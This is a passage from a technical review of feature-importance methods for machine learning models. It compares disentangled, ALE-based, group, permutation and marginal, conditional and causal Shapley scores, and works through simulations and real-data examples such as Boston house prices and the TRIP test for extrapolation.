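The squared weights are 0.8 and 0.2. X₁ contributes 25 to the variance of the outcome, of which 20 goes to Z₁ and 5 to Z₂. Passing these back gives X₁ a credit of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 and X₂ a credit of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8. For linear models with normal features, this is the same as the method Genizi published in 1993 for dividing explained variance.

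Du and colleagues fitted random forests to 2,000 rows and repeated the simulation 100 times. Their method gave X₁ a score of at least 16 and X₂ a smaller positive score, and the two summed to about 25. Ordinary LOCO gave X₁ much less, as expected. Normalised LOCO has a target of 25 at this correlation, but its estimate also shrank, so the correction failed when estimated with forests.

X₂ gets almost a third of the credit even though it adds nothing to X₁. Du and colleagues intend this. A high score means that a feature carries predictive signal, and they warn against using the scores to pick a minimal set of features. A useless feature is guaranteed a score of zero only if it is also independent of the others. Strobl and colleagues would object, since they wanted a measure that gives no importance to features like X₂ that only stand in for others.

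The credit that exact duplicates receive depends on the mapping. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, Z₁ is the value that the two columns share and Z₂ is unrelated noise. Each copy then gets full credit, so the shared information counts twice. If the outcome equals the shared value and has variance 1, that credit is 1 per copy. Under the mapping they use for normal features, each copy equals (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2, and the same formula splits the credit, giving each copy ½. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method defines a family of quantities, one for each mapping, and they advise analysts to report which mapping they used.

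*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* objects to any importance scores that must add up to the variance of the predictions. If f(x) = x₁ + x₂ and the correlation is −0.9, the two effects nearly cancel and the predictions have a variance of only 0.2. Disentangled importance would give each feature 0.1. But changing either feature by one unit while holding the other fixed changes the prediction by one unit, and anyone who later gained separate control over x₁ would find that it mattered a great deal.

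### Adding up small changes

Apley's ALE plots trace a feature's effect through small steps near real rows. In the same paper, he and Jingyu Zhu use those steps to measure importance. They require that, if a model contains xⱼ only in a separate term g(xⱼ), the importance of Xⱼ be the variance of g(Xⱼ), regardless of the other features. This requirement is their main argument against conditional permutation, whose score for such a feature falls towards zero as correlation rises, even though the model uses the feature in the same way. They think marginal permutation has a sensible target but estimates it unreliably.

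The simplest ALE score is the variance of the curve in the plot. The curve shows an average effect, however, so it can be flat when a feature raises the prediction for some rows and lowers it for others. To include interactions, Apley and Zhu keep the individual changes:

1. As for an ALE plot, divide the feature's range into intervals, here with equal numbers of rows, and record each row's change in prediction across its interval.
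2. Join one change from each interval into a path across the whole range, and repeat until every change belongs to a path.
3. Shift the paths so that they all cross zero at the same central value, and take the variance of their heights over all the paths and the feature's values.

Without interactions, all the changes within an interval are equal, the paths coincide, and the score is the variance of g(Xⱼ). With interactions, the score depends on how the changes are linked into paths. Sorting the changes by size is fast, but it makes random roughness in a forest's predictions look like interactions. Apley and Zhu therefore prefer *connected* paths, which link rows with similar values of the other features.

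One test of the ALE scores used 200 rows scattered closely around the line x₁ = x₂, with the outcome x₁ + x₂² plus noise. The two features should score about the same. Over 100 neural networks, the square roots of the ALE scores averaged 0.289 and 0.308, with standard deviations of 0.034 and 0.031. Permutation importance also had similar averages for the two features, 0.474 and 0.513, but its standard deviations were much larger, at 0.130 and 0.187. In its worst run, permutation importance gave 0.201 to one feature and 0.930 to the other, while the worst run for the ALE score gave 0.202 and 0.379.

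A second experiment used 10,000 rows, which reduced the role of chance. X₁, X₂ and X₃ have separate effects of equal variance, X₁ and X₂ also interact, and X₄ has no effect. X₂ and X₃ have a correlation of 0.9. The table compares the square roots of a random forest's scores with those the true function would give.

| Feature | ALE, true function | ALE, forest | Shuffling, true function | Shuffling, forest |
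|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.63 | 1.69 | 2.31 | 2.29 |
| X₂ | 1.63 | 1.65 | 2.31 | 1.87 |
| X₃ | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.63 | 2.01 |
| X₄ | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.15 |

For the forest, shuffling wrongly ranks X₃ above X₂, while ALE ranks them correctly. Both methods gave nearly correct scores for a neural network that was about as accurate on real rows. Apley and Zhu found that the forest predicted much worse than the network away from the data, which probably explains the difference.

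Comparing the average and total scores can also show when a feature matters mainly through interactions. In data on 17,333 hours of bicycle rentals, the working-day feature scored 0.090 for its average effect but 0.561 with interactions included. Working days have rush-hour peaks that disappear on weekends and holidays. In the larger examples, computing the connected score took two or three seconds per feature, while 50 shuffles took between ten seconds and a minute.

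For the duplicate columns, the ALE scores are w² and (1 − w)², exactly half the marginal ones. An even split gives each copy 0.25, against 1 for a single column, so ALE dilutes importance as much as shuffling does. Short steps protect the score from erratic predictions far from the data, although when the copies are exact, even a short step in x₁ with x₂ fixed leaves the data. Short steps also can't undo an arbitrary division of weight between the copies. Apley and Zhu would not count this as a failure, since they want to describe a given model and treat a badly trained one as a separate problem.

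Borgonovo and colleagues tried two other scores built from ALE steps on the ten-feature simulation, and neither worked as well. One averages the squared rate of change at each step, and it gave X₁ and X₂ the same importance as X₃, X₄ and X₅, which have the same coefficient. The other averages the squared changes themselves, so it depends on the length of the steps. For a linear effect, halving the intervals reduces the score to a quarter. The ranking from this second score was also far from the conditional ranking they used as the standard.

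### Scoring features as a group

An analyst who can't decide which of two copies to credit can score them together. Shuffling both columns in the same order gives the pair a score of 2, and refitting without both gives 1, regardless of how training divided the weight between them.

Grouping also helps with near-duplicate features. If Y = X₁ + X₂ and the correlation between the features is 0.9, removing either one and refitting raises the mean squared error by 0.19, but removing both raises it by 3.8. The two separate scores add up to 0.38, a tenth of what the pair contributes.

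The analyst has to decide which features to group together, and correlated features rarely form clearly separate groups. If X₁ and a copy of it are in different groups, each group's refitting score again leaves out the information the two groups share.

Du and colleagues analyzed the 611 HIV viruses that Williamson and colleagues had studied, sorting 832 features into 14 groups and adding up the disentangled scores within each. The three highest-scoring groups were sites that vary together with the antibody's binding site, sites linked to sugar molecules that affect this antibody, and the binding site itself. These groups are correlated, so a refitting score could treat much of what they share as redundant. But with a mapping that gives every copy of a feature full credit, adding up scores would make a group look more important simply because it contained more copies.

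A group score does not show which member matters, but it can prevent a serious misreading of the individual scores. Suppose a hospital runs two blood tests that always give the same result. Refitting gives each test a score of zero, which correctly implies that the hospital can drop either one. The hospital needs the score for the pair to see that it can't drop both.

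## Whether an explanation should follow the model or the data

Suppose a model uses only one of two blood tests that always give the same result. The unused test reveals as much about the prediction as the used one, but researchers disagree about whether it deserves any credit. The fullest debate is over Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the inputs. Marginal Shapley values give the unused test no credit, while conditional ones give it half, as in Janzing and colleagues' example with two identical features.

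*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the choice between the marginal and conditional versions as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based methods. Usage is unsettled. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, but TreeSHAP defaults to the marginal one.

### Splicing rows together

The usual implementation estimates the marginal average for a set of known inputs by keeping their values from the row being explained, taking the other values from a randomly chosen row, and running the model on the combination. It then averages the outputs over many such rows. This creates more unrealistic rows than permutation importance does. Permutation importance replaces one value in a row, whereas a Shapley calculation gives equal weight to known sets of every size, so on average about half the values come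 from another row.

In the earlier height example, splicing could give the four-year-old the twelve-year-old's height of 154 cm. Conditional Shapley values, also called on-manifold values, would instead fill in a height from the distribution of heights among four-year-olds. As with conditional permutation, the analyst has to estimate that distribution.

For a linear model, a feature's marginal value depends only on its own coefficient and its distance from its mean, whereas conditional values are closer together for correlated features. Suppose f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and every feature equals 1 in the row being explained, with means of 0 and variances of 1. The marginal values are 1, 2 and 3. If X₂ and X₃ have a correlation of 0.9 and X₁ is independent of both, the conditional values are 1, 2.45 and 2.55.

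### A loan applicant and a cancer gene

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued that the right version depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone affected by a particular model needs an explanation that is true to the model, while someone using a model to study nature needs one that is true to the data. The paper includes a real-data example of each.

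The first example from Chen and colleagues concerns people who were refused a bank loan. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, using records from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time, and tracked the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further when they used the ranking from marginal Shapley values.

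That result was close to guaranteed because the model is linear in the log odds, so setting a feature to its mean changes the log odds by exactly the negative of the feature's marginal value. The test does show what marginal values measure, but it assumes that an applicant can change one feature without changing the others. Someone who closes a bank account, for example, may change several features at once.

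For the other example, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. If it keeps the wrong one, the causal gene's marginal value is zero. Conditional values spread the credit over the group, and ranking genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 causal genes at every position in the list.

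Chen and colleagues also recovered about as many causal genes by using ordinary marginal values with an elastic net, a linear regression whose penalty tends to spread weight across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. The leukaemia example is therefore partly an argument against explaining a lasso. An analyst who doesn't care about a particular model can choose one that spreads the weight.

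### Learning to fill in the missing inputs

*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argued for conditional Shapley values more generally and developed two ways to estimate them.

- **Generating the missing values.** A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row into a few hidden numbers and reconstructs it, learns the structure of the data. A second encoder learns to estimate the hidden numbers from the known inputs alone. Decoding them produces plausible values for the missing inputs, on which the analyst runs the model.
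- **Predicting the prediction.** A surrogate network receives a row with some inputs masked and learns to predict the original model's output for the complete row. Under squared loss, the best surrogate gives exactly the conditional average, so nobody has to generate any rows.

The autoencoder can serve many models trained on the same data, whereas each model needs its own surrogate. But the surrogate was more accurate and stable, and needed about a tenth as many model runs. The table shows the mean squared difference between the model's output for the complete row and the estimate from the known inputs.

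| Data | Splicing | Autoencoder | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The error cannot reach zero, because the known inputs don't fully determine the output. For the drug data, Frye and colleagues could calculate the best achievable error, 0.0436, and the surrogate almost matched it. The comparison with splicing is less informative, since the conditional average minimises this error by definition. Taufiq and colleagues object that training the surrogate is even harder than training the original model.

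Frye and colleagues also used the drug data to compare conditional values with refitting. They trained a random forest to predict, from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs, whether a person had ever taken LSD. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and divided the gains in accuracy by Shapley's rule. The results agreed with the conditional values of the original forest. As a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, its conditional values come to describe how informative each feature is about the outcome.

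Frye and colleagues' strongest evidence against splicing comes from outlier detection. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all the features are noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the outliers, which make up 1% of the points, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a detector made of random trees, classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features received the five largest credits. Explanations based on marginal values were wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while those based on conditional values were wrong far less often.

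About half of all splices join rows with opposite hidden values. These splices mix zeros and ones, so the detector flags them as outliers. This makes outlier detection an unusually hard case for marginal values, because the detector is designed to react to the kind of row that splicing creates.

Because marginal values depend on behaviour away from the data, an audit based on them can miss a model's dependence on a sensitive feature.

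### When credit for accuracy turns negative

Frye and colleagues summarise a whole classifier by averaging the Shapley values of the probability it assigns to the correct label. These averages add up to the model's accuracy above a baseline, so one would expect each average to be a feature's share of that accuracy. For a neural network that classified abalone as young or old from eight highly correlated measurements, one feature's marginal share was far below zero, while the conditional shares were all positive.

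They illustrate the cause with disease severity, treatment and mortality. As a numerical example, suppose half the patients are severely ill, half receive intensive treatment, and 90% have either both or neither. The probability of death is 0.2, plus 0.6 for severe illness, minus 0.1 for intensive treatment, and the model has learned this exactly.

| | Severity | Treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
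| Marginal | 0.156 | −0.019 | 0.137 |
| Conditional | 0.100 | 0.037 | 0.137 |

With no interaction between the features, a feature's marginal share is twice the product of its coefficient and its covariance with the outcome. Treatment has a negative coefficient because it lowers the predicted risk, but its covariance with death is positive because treated patients are sicker and die more often. Its share is therefore negative, and a reader could wrongly conclude that knowing the treatment makes the model less accurate. Every combination of severity and treatment occurs, and the model is right about all of them, so a negative share can arise even when the model is perfect and isn't extrapolating.

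### Intervening only where there are data

The compromise by Taufiq and colleagues, ManifoldShap, intervenes on the known inputs but keeps only the resulting rows that fall in a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ]

Z can be the region where the data density exceeds a threshold, or the smallest region that contains, for example, 99.9% of the data. In practice, the analyst trains a classifier to decide which spliced rows lie in Z. The value v(S) is the expected prediction when the inputs in S are known. If two models differ by at most δ inside Z, their values of v(S) also differ by at most δ, however much the models differ elsewhere.

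Taufiq and colleagues tested the model f(x) = x₁ on two normal features with a correlation of 0.85. Marginal values never rank the unused x₂ first. ManifoldShap ranked it first for 4% of 500 points, and conditional values for more than 30%. The formula for conditional values with two features implies 32%, because x₂ ranks first whenever x₁ lies between 0 and 0.85x₂. Taufiq and colleagues then changed the model by adding 5x₂ outside a region holding 99.9% of the data. Marginal values ranked x₂ first for more than half the points in this model, and ManifoldShap for about 10%. They treat the marginal result as an error because they compare it with the original model. An auditor of the altered model could reply that the model does use x₂.

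ManifoldShap loses some of the guarantees that make Shapley values attractive. An input that doesn't affect the model's output is sure to get zero credit only if Z doesn't restrict that input, whatever the values of the others. Correlated data usually fail this condition because they fill a narrow diagonal band. Two inputs with identical roles in the model are sure to get equal credit only if swapping them also leaves the data distribution and Z unchanged. The credits still add up to the prediction minus an average prediction, but that average is taken inside Z instead of overall.

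A larger region Z brings the credits closer to marginal values but makes them more sensitive to unrealistic rows. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the method departs most from the causal effects when the data are sparse or lie close to a low-dimensional surface, which is also when splicing does the most damage.

### Adding causes from outside the model

Janzing and colleagues treat an intervention as a change to one model input that leaves the others alone. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) instead intervene on the feature in the world, so its effects on other features count too. For example, changing the season also changes the temperature. This lets them divide a feature's credit into a direct effect, through its own input, and an indirect effect, through the features it influences.

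Suppose a model of bicycle rentals uses only temperature, with f(x) = x₂, and both season (X₁) and temperature have mean 0. On a day with x₁ = 1, the expected temperature is 0.8. The credit for season depends on the method and on what causes what:

| Relation between the features | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes X₂ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| X₂ causes X₁ | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
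| Each affects the other | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Only the causal column changes with the causal structure, because the data alone cannot distinguish the four cases. The analyst must therefore supply a rough causal order of the features and, for features at the same level, say whether they affect one another or share a hidden cause.

Heskes and colleagues compared two days in rental data from Washington, D.C., 10 October and 3 December 2012. Both days were about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal values also credited the season, so the explanations differed between the cool autumn day and the mild winter one. Heskes and colleagues consider this closer to how people explain events, but call for user studies to confirm it.

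*Asymmetric* Shapley values, a related approach, use only orders in which causes come before their effects, which moves all the indirect credit to the root cause. Heskes and colleagues show that these values can be unstable. If a model outputs 1 when two independent coin tosses differ and 0 when they match, each toss gets a credit of ¼ when the tosses differ. Declaring that one toss precedes the other, with no influence between them, changes the credits to 0 for the first toss and ½ for the second.

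Rozenfeld, who rejects conditional values as confusing correlation with causation, welcomes causal information from outside the data. Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, also examines the weakness of the marginal values he prefers. In his example, X₁ is standard normal, and X₂ is 1 when X₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. The outcome is a line with one slope below zero and another above it. If the slopes are 1 and 2, his formulas give these credits for the row x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1:

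| Model or method | Credit to X₁ | Credit to X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, regression that extends both lines | 1.55 | 0.05 |
| Marginal, tree that splits on x₂ first | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Marginal, tree that never uses x₂ | 1.60 | 0 |
| Conditional, any of these models | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Causal, X₁ determines X₂ | 1.60 | 0 |
| Causal, X₂ determines the sign of X₁ | 0.40 | 1.20 |

All three models make the same predictions for real rows. Their marginal credits differ because the models extrapolate differently to rows where x₁ is negative and x₂ is 1, or the reverse. The conditional credits are the average of the two causal rows, as Rozenfeld proved for two features in an earlier paper.

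His remedy is to divide the data into strata and splice only rows from the same stratum. The average prediction differs between strata, and the analyst uses causal knowledge to decide which feature gets credit for that difference. He applied this to about 680,000 French car insurance policies, where a driver's claims record (the bonus-malus score) depends strongly on age. Splicing only drivers of the same age changed the credits for the claims record considerably but barely affected the other features. It also showed that a given score counted more heavily against older drivers, which ordinary marginal values had obscured. However, choosing replacement rows with the same age is a form of conditioning. The procedure differs from ordinary conditional values mainly in that the analyst states the causal direction instead of averaging over both directions.

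### Two comparisons in practice

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) compares marginal and conditional Shapley values in a fairness audit. The audit trains a second classifier, the inspector, to guess a person's demographic group from the Shapley values of a model's prediction for that person. If the inspector does better than chance, the model treats the groups differently. On four tasks from US census data (income, employment, moving house and commuting time), the inspector's accuracy with marginal and conditional values differed by about one part in a million. For income, the area under the ROC curve was 0.736438 with marginal values and 0.736439 with conditional ones.

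This is weak evidence that the choice is unimportant. Both the model and the inspector were linear, so extrapolation caused little trouble. When the model is linear and the features are normally distributed, conditional values are also a linear transformation of the features, and a linear inspector can largely undo that transformation. But nearly all the inspector's coefficients for income also matched closely, which suggests that the two calculations returned almost the same credits. That is surprising for features such as age and marital status, and a flexible model could give a very different result.

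*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice matters to people. Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases with one of eight kinds of Shapley value or with no explanation. None of the eight reliably made their decisions more accurate. Conditional values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, while the 11% increase for marginal values was not statistically significant. Participants found explanations clearest when the software drew each missing input separately, which ignores every correlation.

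### What a non-zero score allows one to conclude

A non-zero marginal Shapley value implies that the model uses the feature, as does a non-zero permutation score, whether marginal or conditional. A non-zero conditional Shapley value implies only that the feature carries information about the model's prediction. Ewald and colleagues worked out when an analyst can also draw conclusions about the outcome itself. Like Debeer and Strobl, they distinguish a feature that helps predict the outcome by itself from one that still helps when all the others are known, and they note that no single score can show both.

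| Non-zero score | Conclusion about the outcome | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal permutation importance | Associated with the feature | The feature is independent of the others among cases with the same outcome |
| Accuracy of a model trained on this feature alone, above a constant prediction | Associated with the feature | The model is the best possible |
| Conditional permutation importance | Associated with the feature, given all the others | The replacement values come from the true conditional distribution |
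| Refitting without the feature (LOCO) | Associated with the feature, given all the others | Both models are the best possible |
| Conditional SAGE value | Associated with the feature, given some set of the others, possibly none | The model is the best possible |

SAGE applies Shapley's rule to a model's overall reduction in loss rather than to a single prediction. The results that require the best possible model hold for squared loss and for cross-entropy, which scores the predicted probabilities. Ewald and colleagues could not give a clear rule for the marginal version of SAGE.

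These conclusions apply to exact scores. An estimated score is rarely exactly zero, so the analyst also needs a confidence interval. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, two packages that compute conditional Shapley importance, *shapr* and *xplainfi*, do not provide intervals with established coverage.

A feature can score zero and still be associated with the outcome. Under squared loss, for example, the best model ignores a feature that affects only the spread of the outcome, so that feature scores zero. With cross-entropy and the best possible model, a conditional or refitting score of zero does imply that the feature adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide.

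Ewald and colleagues tested the rules on 10,000 simulated rows. X₂ is almost a copy of X₁, and X₄ is a slightly noisy copy of X₃. The outcome is X₄ + X₅ + X₄X₅ plus noise, so neither X₁ nor X₂ is associated with it. A linear model with interactions still included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, and both features received positive permutation scores, as in their earlier example of a model that subtracts one copy of a feature from another.

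Conditional permutation and refitting identified only X₅ as important, and Ewald and colleagues describe it as the only feature associated with the outcome given all the others. Strictly, X₄ qualifies too, because its noise enters the outcome but not X₃. But leaving out X₄ would raise the best achievable squared error by only about 0.02, compared with about 2 for X₅, so X₄'s score is easy to mistake for zero.

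## How large the distortion is and how to detect it

Ewald and colleagues' rules apply to exact scores, but an analyst has only scores from a fitted model. Researchers have measured how much shuffling distorts those scores, but their results depend on which score they take as correct.

### Two parts of one gap

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation of Hooker, Mentch and Zhou with 2,000 rows and 50 runs, again fitting a linear regression, a neural network and a random forest. They used the conditional target as the true value, which for X₁ and X₂ is 0.167 when the two features are independent and 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9.

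At a correlation of 0.9, ordinary shuffling gave X₁ and X₂ scores near 0.167 in the linear regression and the network, and higher scores in the forest. Borgonovo and colleagues say their restricted methods reduce scores inflated by extrapolation errors. That description is misleading for the linear regression, because the model is almost exactly right everywhere. Its score exceeds 0.033 only because ordinary shuffling has a different target, the marginal value of 0.167.

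The gap between a shuffling score and the conditional target therefore has two parts:

score − conditional target = (marginal target − conditional target) + (score − marginal target)

If a forest gave X₁ a score of 0.25, for example, the gap would be 0.217, of which 0.134 would come from the choice of target and 0.083 from the model's errors. The 0.083 would not measure extrapolation exactly, because a forest also makes errors on real rows. The forests here explained about 85% of the variance in new data, compared with 99% for the other two models. Forests tend to flatten each feature's effect, which lowers the feature's score, so the excess over 0.167 may understate the extrapolation bias.

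The result for neural networks differs from that in the 2021 article, where networks ranked X₁ and X₂ above the other features with the same coefficient. Training may explain part of the difference. Borgonovo and colleagues' networks had a mean squared error of about 0.01, the variance of the noise, so they had learned the linear function almost perfectly. Ranks also exaggerate small errors. X₁ to X₅ tie under the marginal target, so a slight but consistent excess in the importance of X₁ and X₂ puts them on top.

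With conditional replacement, using either residuals on the normal-score scale or knockoffs, the scores for the regression and the network were close to the conditional target. The forest's scores varied more.

### Boston house prices

Borgonovo and colleagues also analyzed a standard data set of Boston house values, with 506 rows and 13 features. The house values, in thousands of dollars, have a mean of 22.5 and a variance of 84.3. They kept the three most accurate of several models. In test data, a linear regression with a product term for every pair of features explained 92% of the variance, a neural network 85%, and a random forest 80%.

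The most accurate model had the most distorted scores. In the linear regression, ordinary shuffling ranked ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, as the most important feature, with a score of about 220. With ZN shuffled, the model therefore did much worse than always predicting the average value.

| Feature | Ordinary shuffle | Residuals on the normal-score scale | Knockoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
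| ZN (zoning) | 220 | 0.72 | 54 |
| CRIM (crime rate) | 95 | 0.65 | not stated |

The choice of target can hardly explain the fall from 220 to 0.72. Under the formulas for linear models, the other features would have to predict 99.7% of the variance in zoning to produce a fall this large. The corresponding figure for the crime rate is 99.3%. The calculation is only rough for a model with product terms, but these percentages are implausibly high.

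The two restricted methods also disagree with each other. Borgonovo and colleagues expect both to estimate the conditional target, but one score for ZN is 75 times the other, so at least one must be far off. ZN is zero in most rows, which makes it a poor fit for a method that converts each value to a percentile. The figure of 0.72 is therefore not a reliable estimate of the importance of zoning, although 220 is clearly too high.

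Shapley values were distorted too. For row 63, which had an actual value of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, the property-tax rate (TAX) received a credit of 448. The credits for this row add up to only about −16.5, so the other features' credits total roughly −465. Credits for access to highways (RAD) went as low as about −400. The model's predictions for some of the spliced rows used to compute these values were near −1,000, or minus a million dollars.

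Borgonovo and colleagues describe the impact of extrapolation on the neural network and the forest as low. This is true of the network's ranking, since RAD and TAX came first under every method. But the network's ordinary score for RAD was about 300% higher than the score from shuffled residuals and 200% higher than the one from knockoffs. By the same rough formula, a fourfold difference can arise without extrapolation error if the other features predict 75% of the variance in RAD. Because the true function behind house prices is unknown, we can't tell how much of the gap is extrapolation error, as we could in the simulation. The forest's scores changed much less than those of the other two models.

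### Why the worst model changes with the task

In the ten-feature simulation, the forest was the worst of the three models and linear regression was the best. The order was reversed in the Boston data because the regression there included product terms.

Suppose two features both run from 0 to 100, but in every real row at least one of them is below 1. Their product never exceeds 100 in the data, so an error of 0.1 in its coefficient changes a real prediction by at most 10. After a shuffle, both features can be near 100 in the same row. The product is then near 10,000, and the same error changes the prediction by about 1,000. With 13 features there are 78 pairwise products, and the training data may not determine some of their coefficients precisely.

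A forest cannot make errors of this size. Each tree predicts an average of training outcomes, so a forest trained on house values between 5 and 50 never predicts −1,000. But its predictions can still be wrong within the range of the training outcomes, as they are in the empty corners of the ten-feature simulation.

Accuracy on held-out rows does not reveal either problem. In the 10,000-row simulation in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, a neural network, boosted trees and a random forest each explained about 97% of the variance in cross-validation, the most any model could. Their marginal Shapley scores, here the square root of the average squared credit, still ranked the features differently. The first column follows from the equation that generated the data.

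| Feature | True function | Network | Boosted trees | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.29 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| X₂ | 1.29 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| X₃ | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.37 |

The forest ranks X₃ first of the three, although it should be last. Boosted trees make a smaller error of the same kind. Both tree-based models predict less accurately than the network away from the data.

Networks are not always safer. In the worst of the same paper's 100 runs with 200 rows, a network's Shapley scores were 0.689 and 0.005 for two features of nearly equal importance.

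More data helps only if shuffled rows stay within the region where real data can occur, a condition that *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) calls support positivity. Conditional importance does not need this assumption.

### Benchmarks with known answers

An example in *xplainfi* shows a much smaller distortion. The outcome is 2X₁ + X₃ plus a little noise. X₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁ but no effect on the outcome, and X₄ is pure noise. The table compares a random forest's scores from a 5,000-row data set with the targets given by the linear formulas.

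| Feature | Marginal target | Ordinary shuffle | Conditional target | Knockoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 8 | 6.67 | 2.88 | 3.06 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.004 |
| X₃ | 2 | 1.82 | 2 | 1.87 |
| X₄ | 0 | 0.00002 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Here the choice of target affects the scores far more than the forest's errors do. Changing the target lowers the correct score of X₁ from 8 to 2.88, while the false score of X₂ is about 2% of X₁'s. The forest's score for X₁ is also *below* its marginal target. An analyst who compared only the ordinary and knockoff scores of X₁ would see a drop of more than half and might wrongly attribute it to extrapolation.

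Boosted trees did better still. Their shuffling scores, as shares of the outcome's variance, were 1.62 for X₁ and 0.38 for X₃, close to the targets of about 1.6 and 0.4, and 0.001 for X₂. But the 95% confidence interval for X₂, 0.0005 to 0.0017, excluded zero. A confidence interval for a shuffling score measures only sampling variation, so it can make a tiny false score look like a real effect.

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) simulated ten kinds of data with 18 features each, 12 of them pure noise. They gave most of the methods the true function instead of a fitted model, which removed most of the model error and isolated differences in what the methods measure. In one design, the function uses six features that form three nearly identical pairs. Permutation importance gave all six high scores, but LOCO, which has to refit a model, scored them about as low as the noise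 features.

Conditional methods also have estimation problems. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports a simulation with 500 rows in which nominal 95% intervals for two highly correlated features contained the true conditional values only 77% and 70% of the time.

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, the newest comparison, tests tabular foundation models against boosted trees and a penalised linear regression. Tabular foundation models are trained in advance on many tables and then take labelled rows as context, without further training. They generally recovered true importance as well as the other models did, and often better, most clearly for how well a feature predicts on its own. The study uses refitting and conditional Shapley scores, so it does not test how these models predict on shuffled rows.

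### The TRIP test

With real data the marginal target is unknown, but an analyst can check how far shuffling moves rows from the training data. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) develops a significance test for random forests based on this idea.

1. Add a baseline column of random numbers between 0 and 1, unrelated to everything else, and train the forest.
2. Shuffle feature j. In each tree, find the leaf that a shuffled row reaches and the training rows in that leaf. Average the distances from the shuffled row to all these training rows, over all the trees.
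3. Restore feature j, shuffle the baseline column, and compute the same average for each row.
4. Subtract the baseline distance from the feature's distance in each row, and average the differences.
5. Randomly swap the labels "feature" and "baseline" within each row and recompute the average difference. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are more extreme than the original one.

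In symbols, let D(x) be the average distance in step 2, where Lₜ(x) is the set of training rows in the leaf that x reaches in tree t, and d is the ordinary straight-line distance:

D(x) = Σₜ Σ_{z in Lₜ(x)} d(x, z) / Σₜ |Lₜ(x)|

With m rows, the test statistic is

s = (1/m) Σᵢ [ Dᵢ(feature shuffled) − Dᵢ(baseline shuffled) ]

The swapping is valid only if the two labels are exchangeable, meaning that a swap leaves the joint distribution of the distances unchanged. Differences that average zero can still be skewed, so a zero average does not guarantee exchangeability, contrary to what Foote and Krizanc argue. The labels are exchangeable for new rows when the feature is independent of the others, because shuffling either the feature or the baseline then leaves the distribution of rows unchanged. Strictly, then, the test is for dependence that the forest's leaves can reveal.

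Foote and Krizanc tried the test on four simulated designs, each with 500 rows and eight features. They generated ten data sets per design and shuffled each feature 25 times. For two features with a correlation of 0.75, the p-values were between 0.0001 and 0.0002. The test also detected the dependence between the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Each nearly determines the other, but a correlation matrix would have missed this because they are uncorrelated. In blocks of three features with a correlation of only 0.25, the middle half of the p-values lay between roughly 0.3 and 0.75, so the test gave little indication of the correlation. The ordinary scores in these blocks were only slightly higher than the conditional ones.

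They judged the test by whether it flagged features whose ordinary score was well above their conditional score. This criterion doesn't separate error from the difference between the two targets. At a correlation of 0.75, even a perfect model gives a marginal score of 2 and a conditional score of 0.875, so a large gap is not evidence of error. Their third design is more convincing. It has two blocks of three correlated features and two independent features, all with the same coefficient and variance. All eight should tie under the marginal target, and the independent features should rank first under the conditional target. Ordinary shuffling ranked the independent features last, which is wrong under both targets.

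Foote and Krizanc report distributions of p-values rather than rates of false alarms or missed detections. For independent features, the median p-value was well above 0.5 in the first design and above 0.75 in the third. An exactly calibrated one-sided test would have a median of 0.5, so their test may be too cautious. They advise against a strict cutoff of 0.05 because a weaker signal may justify computing conditional scores when several features are closely ranked.

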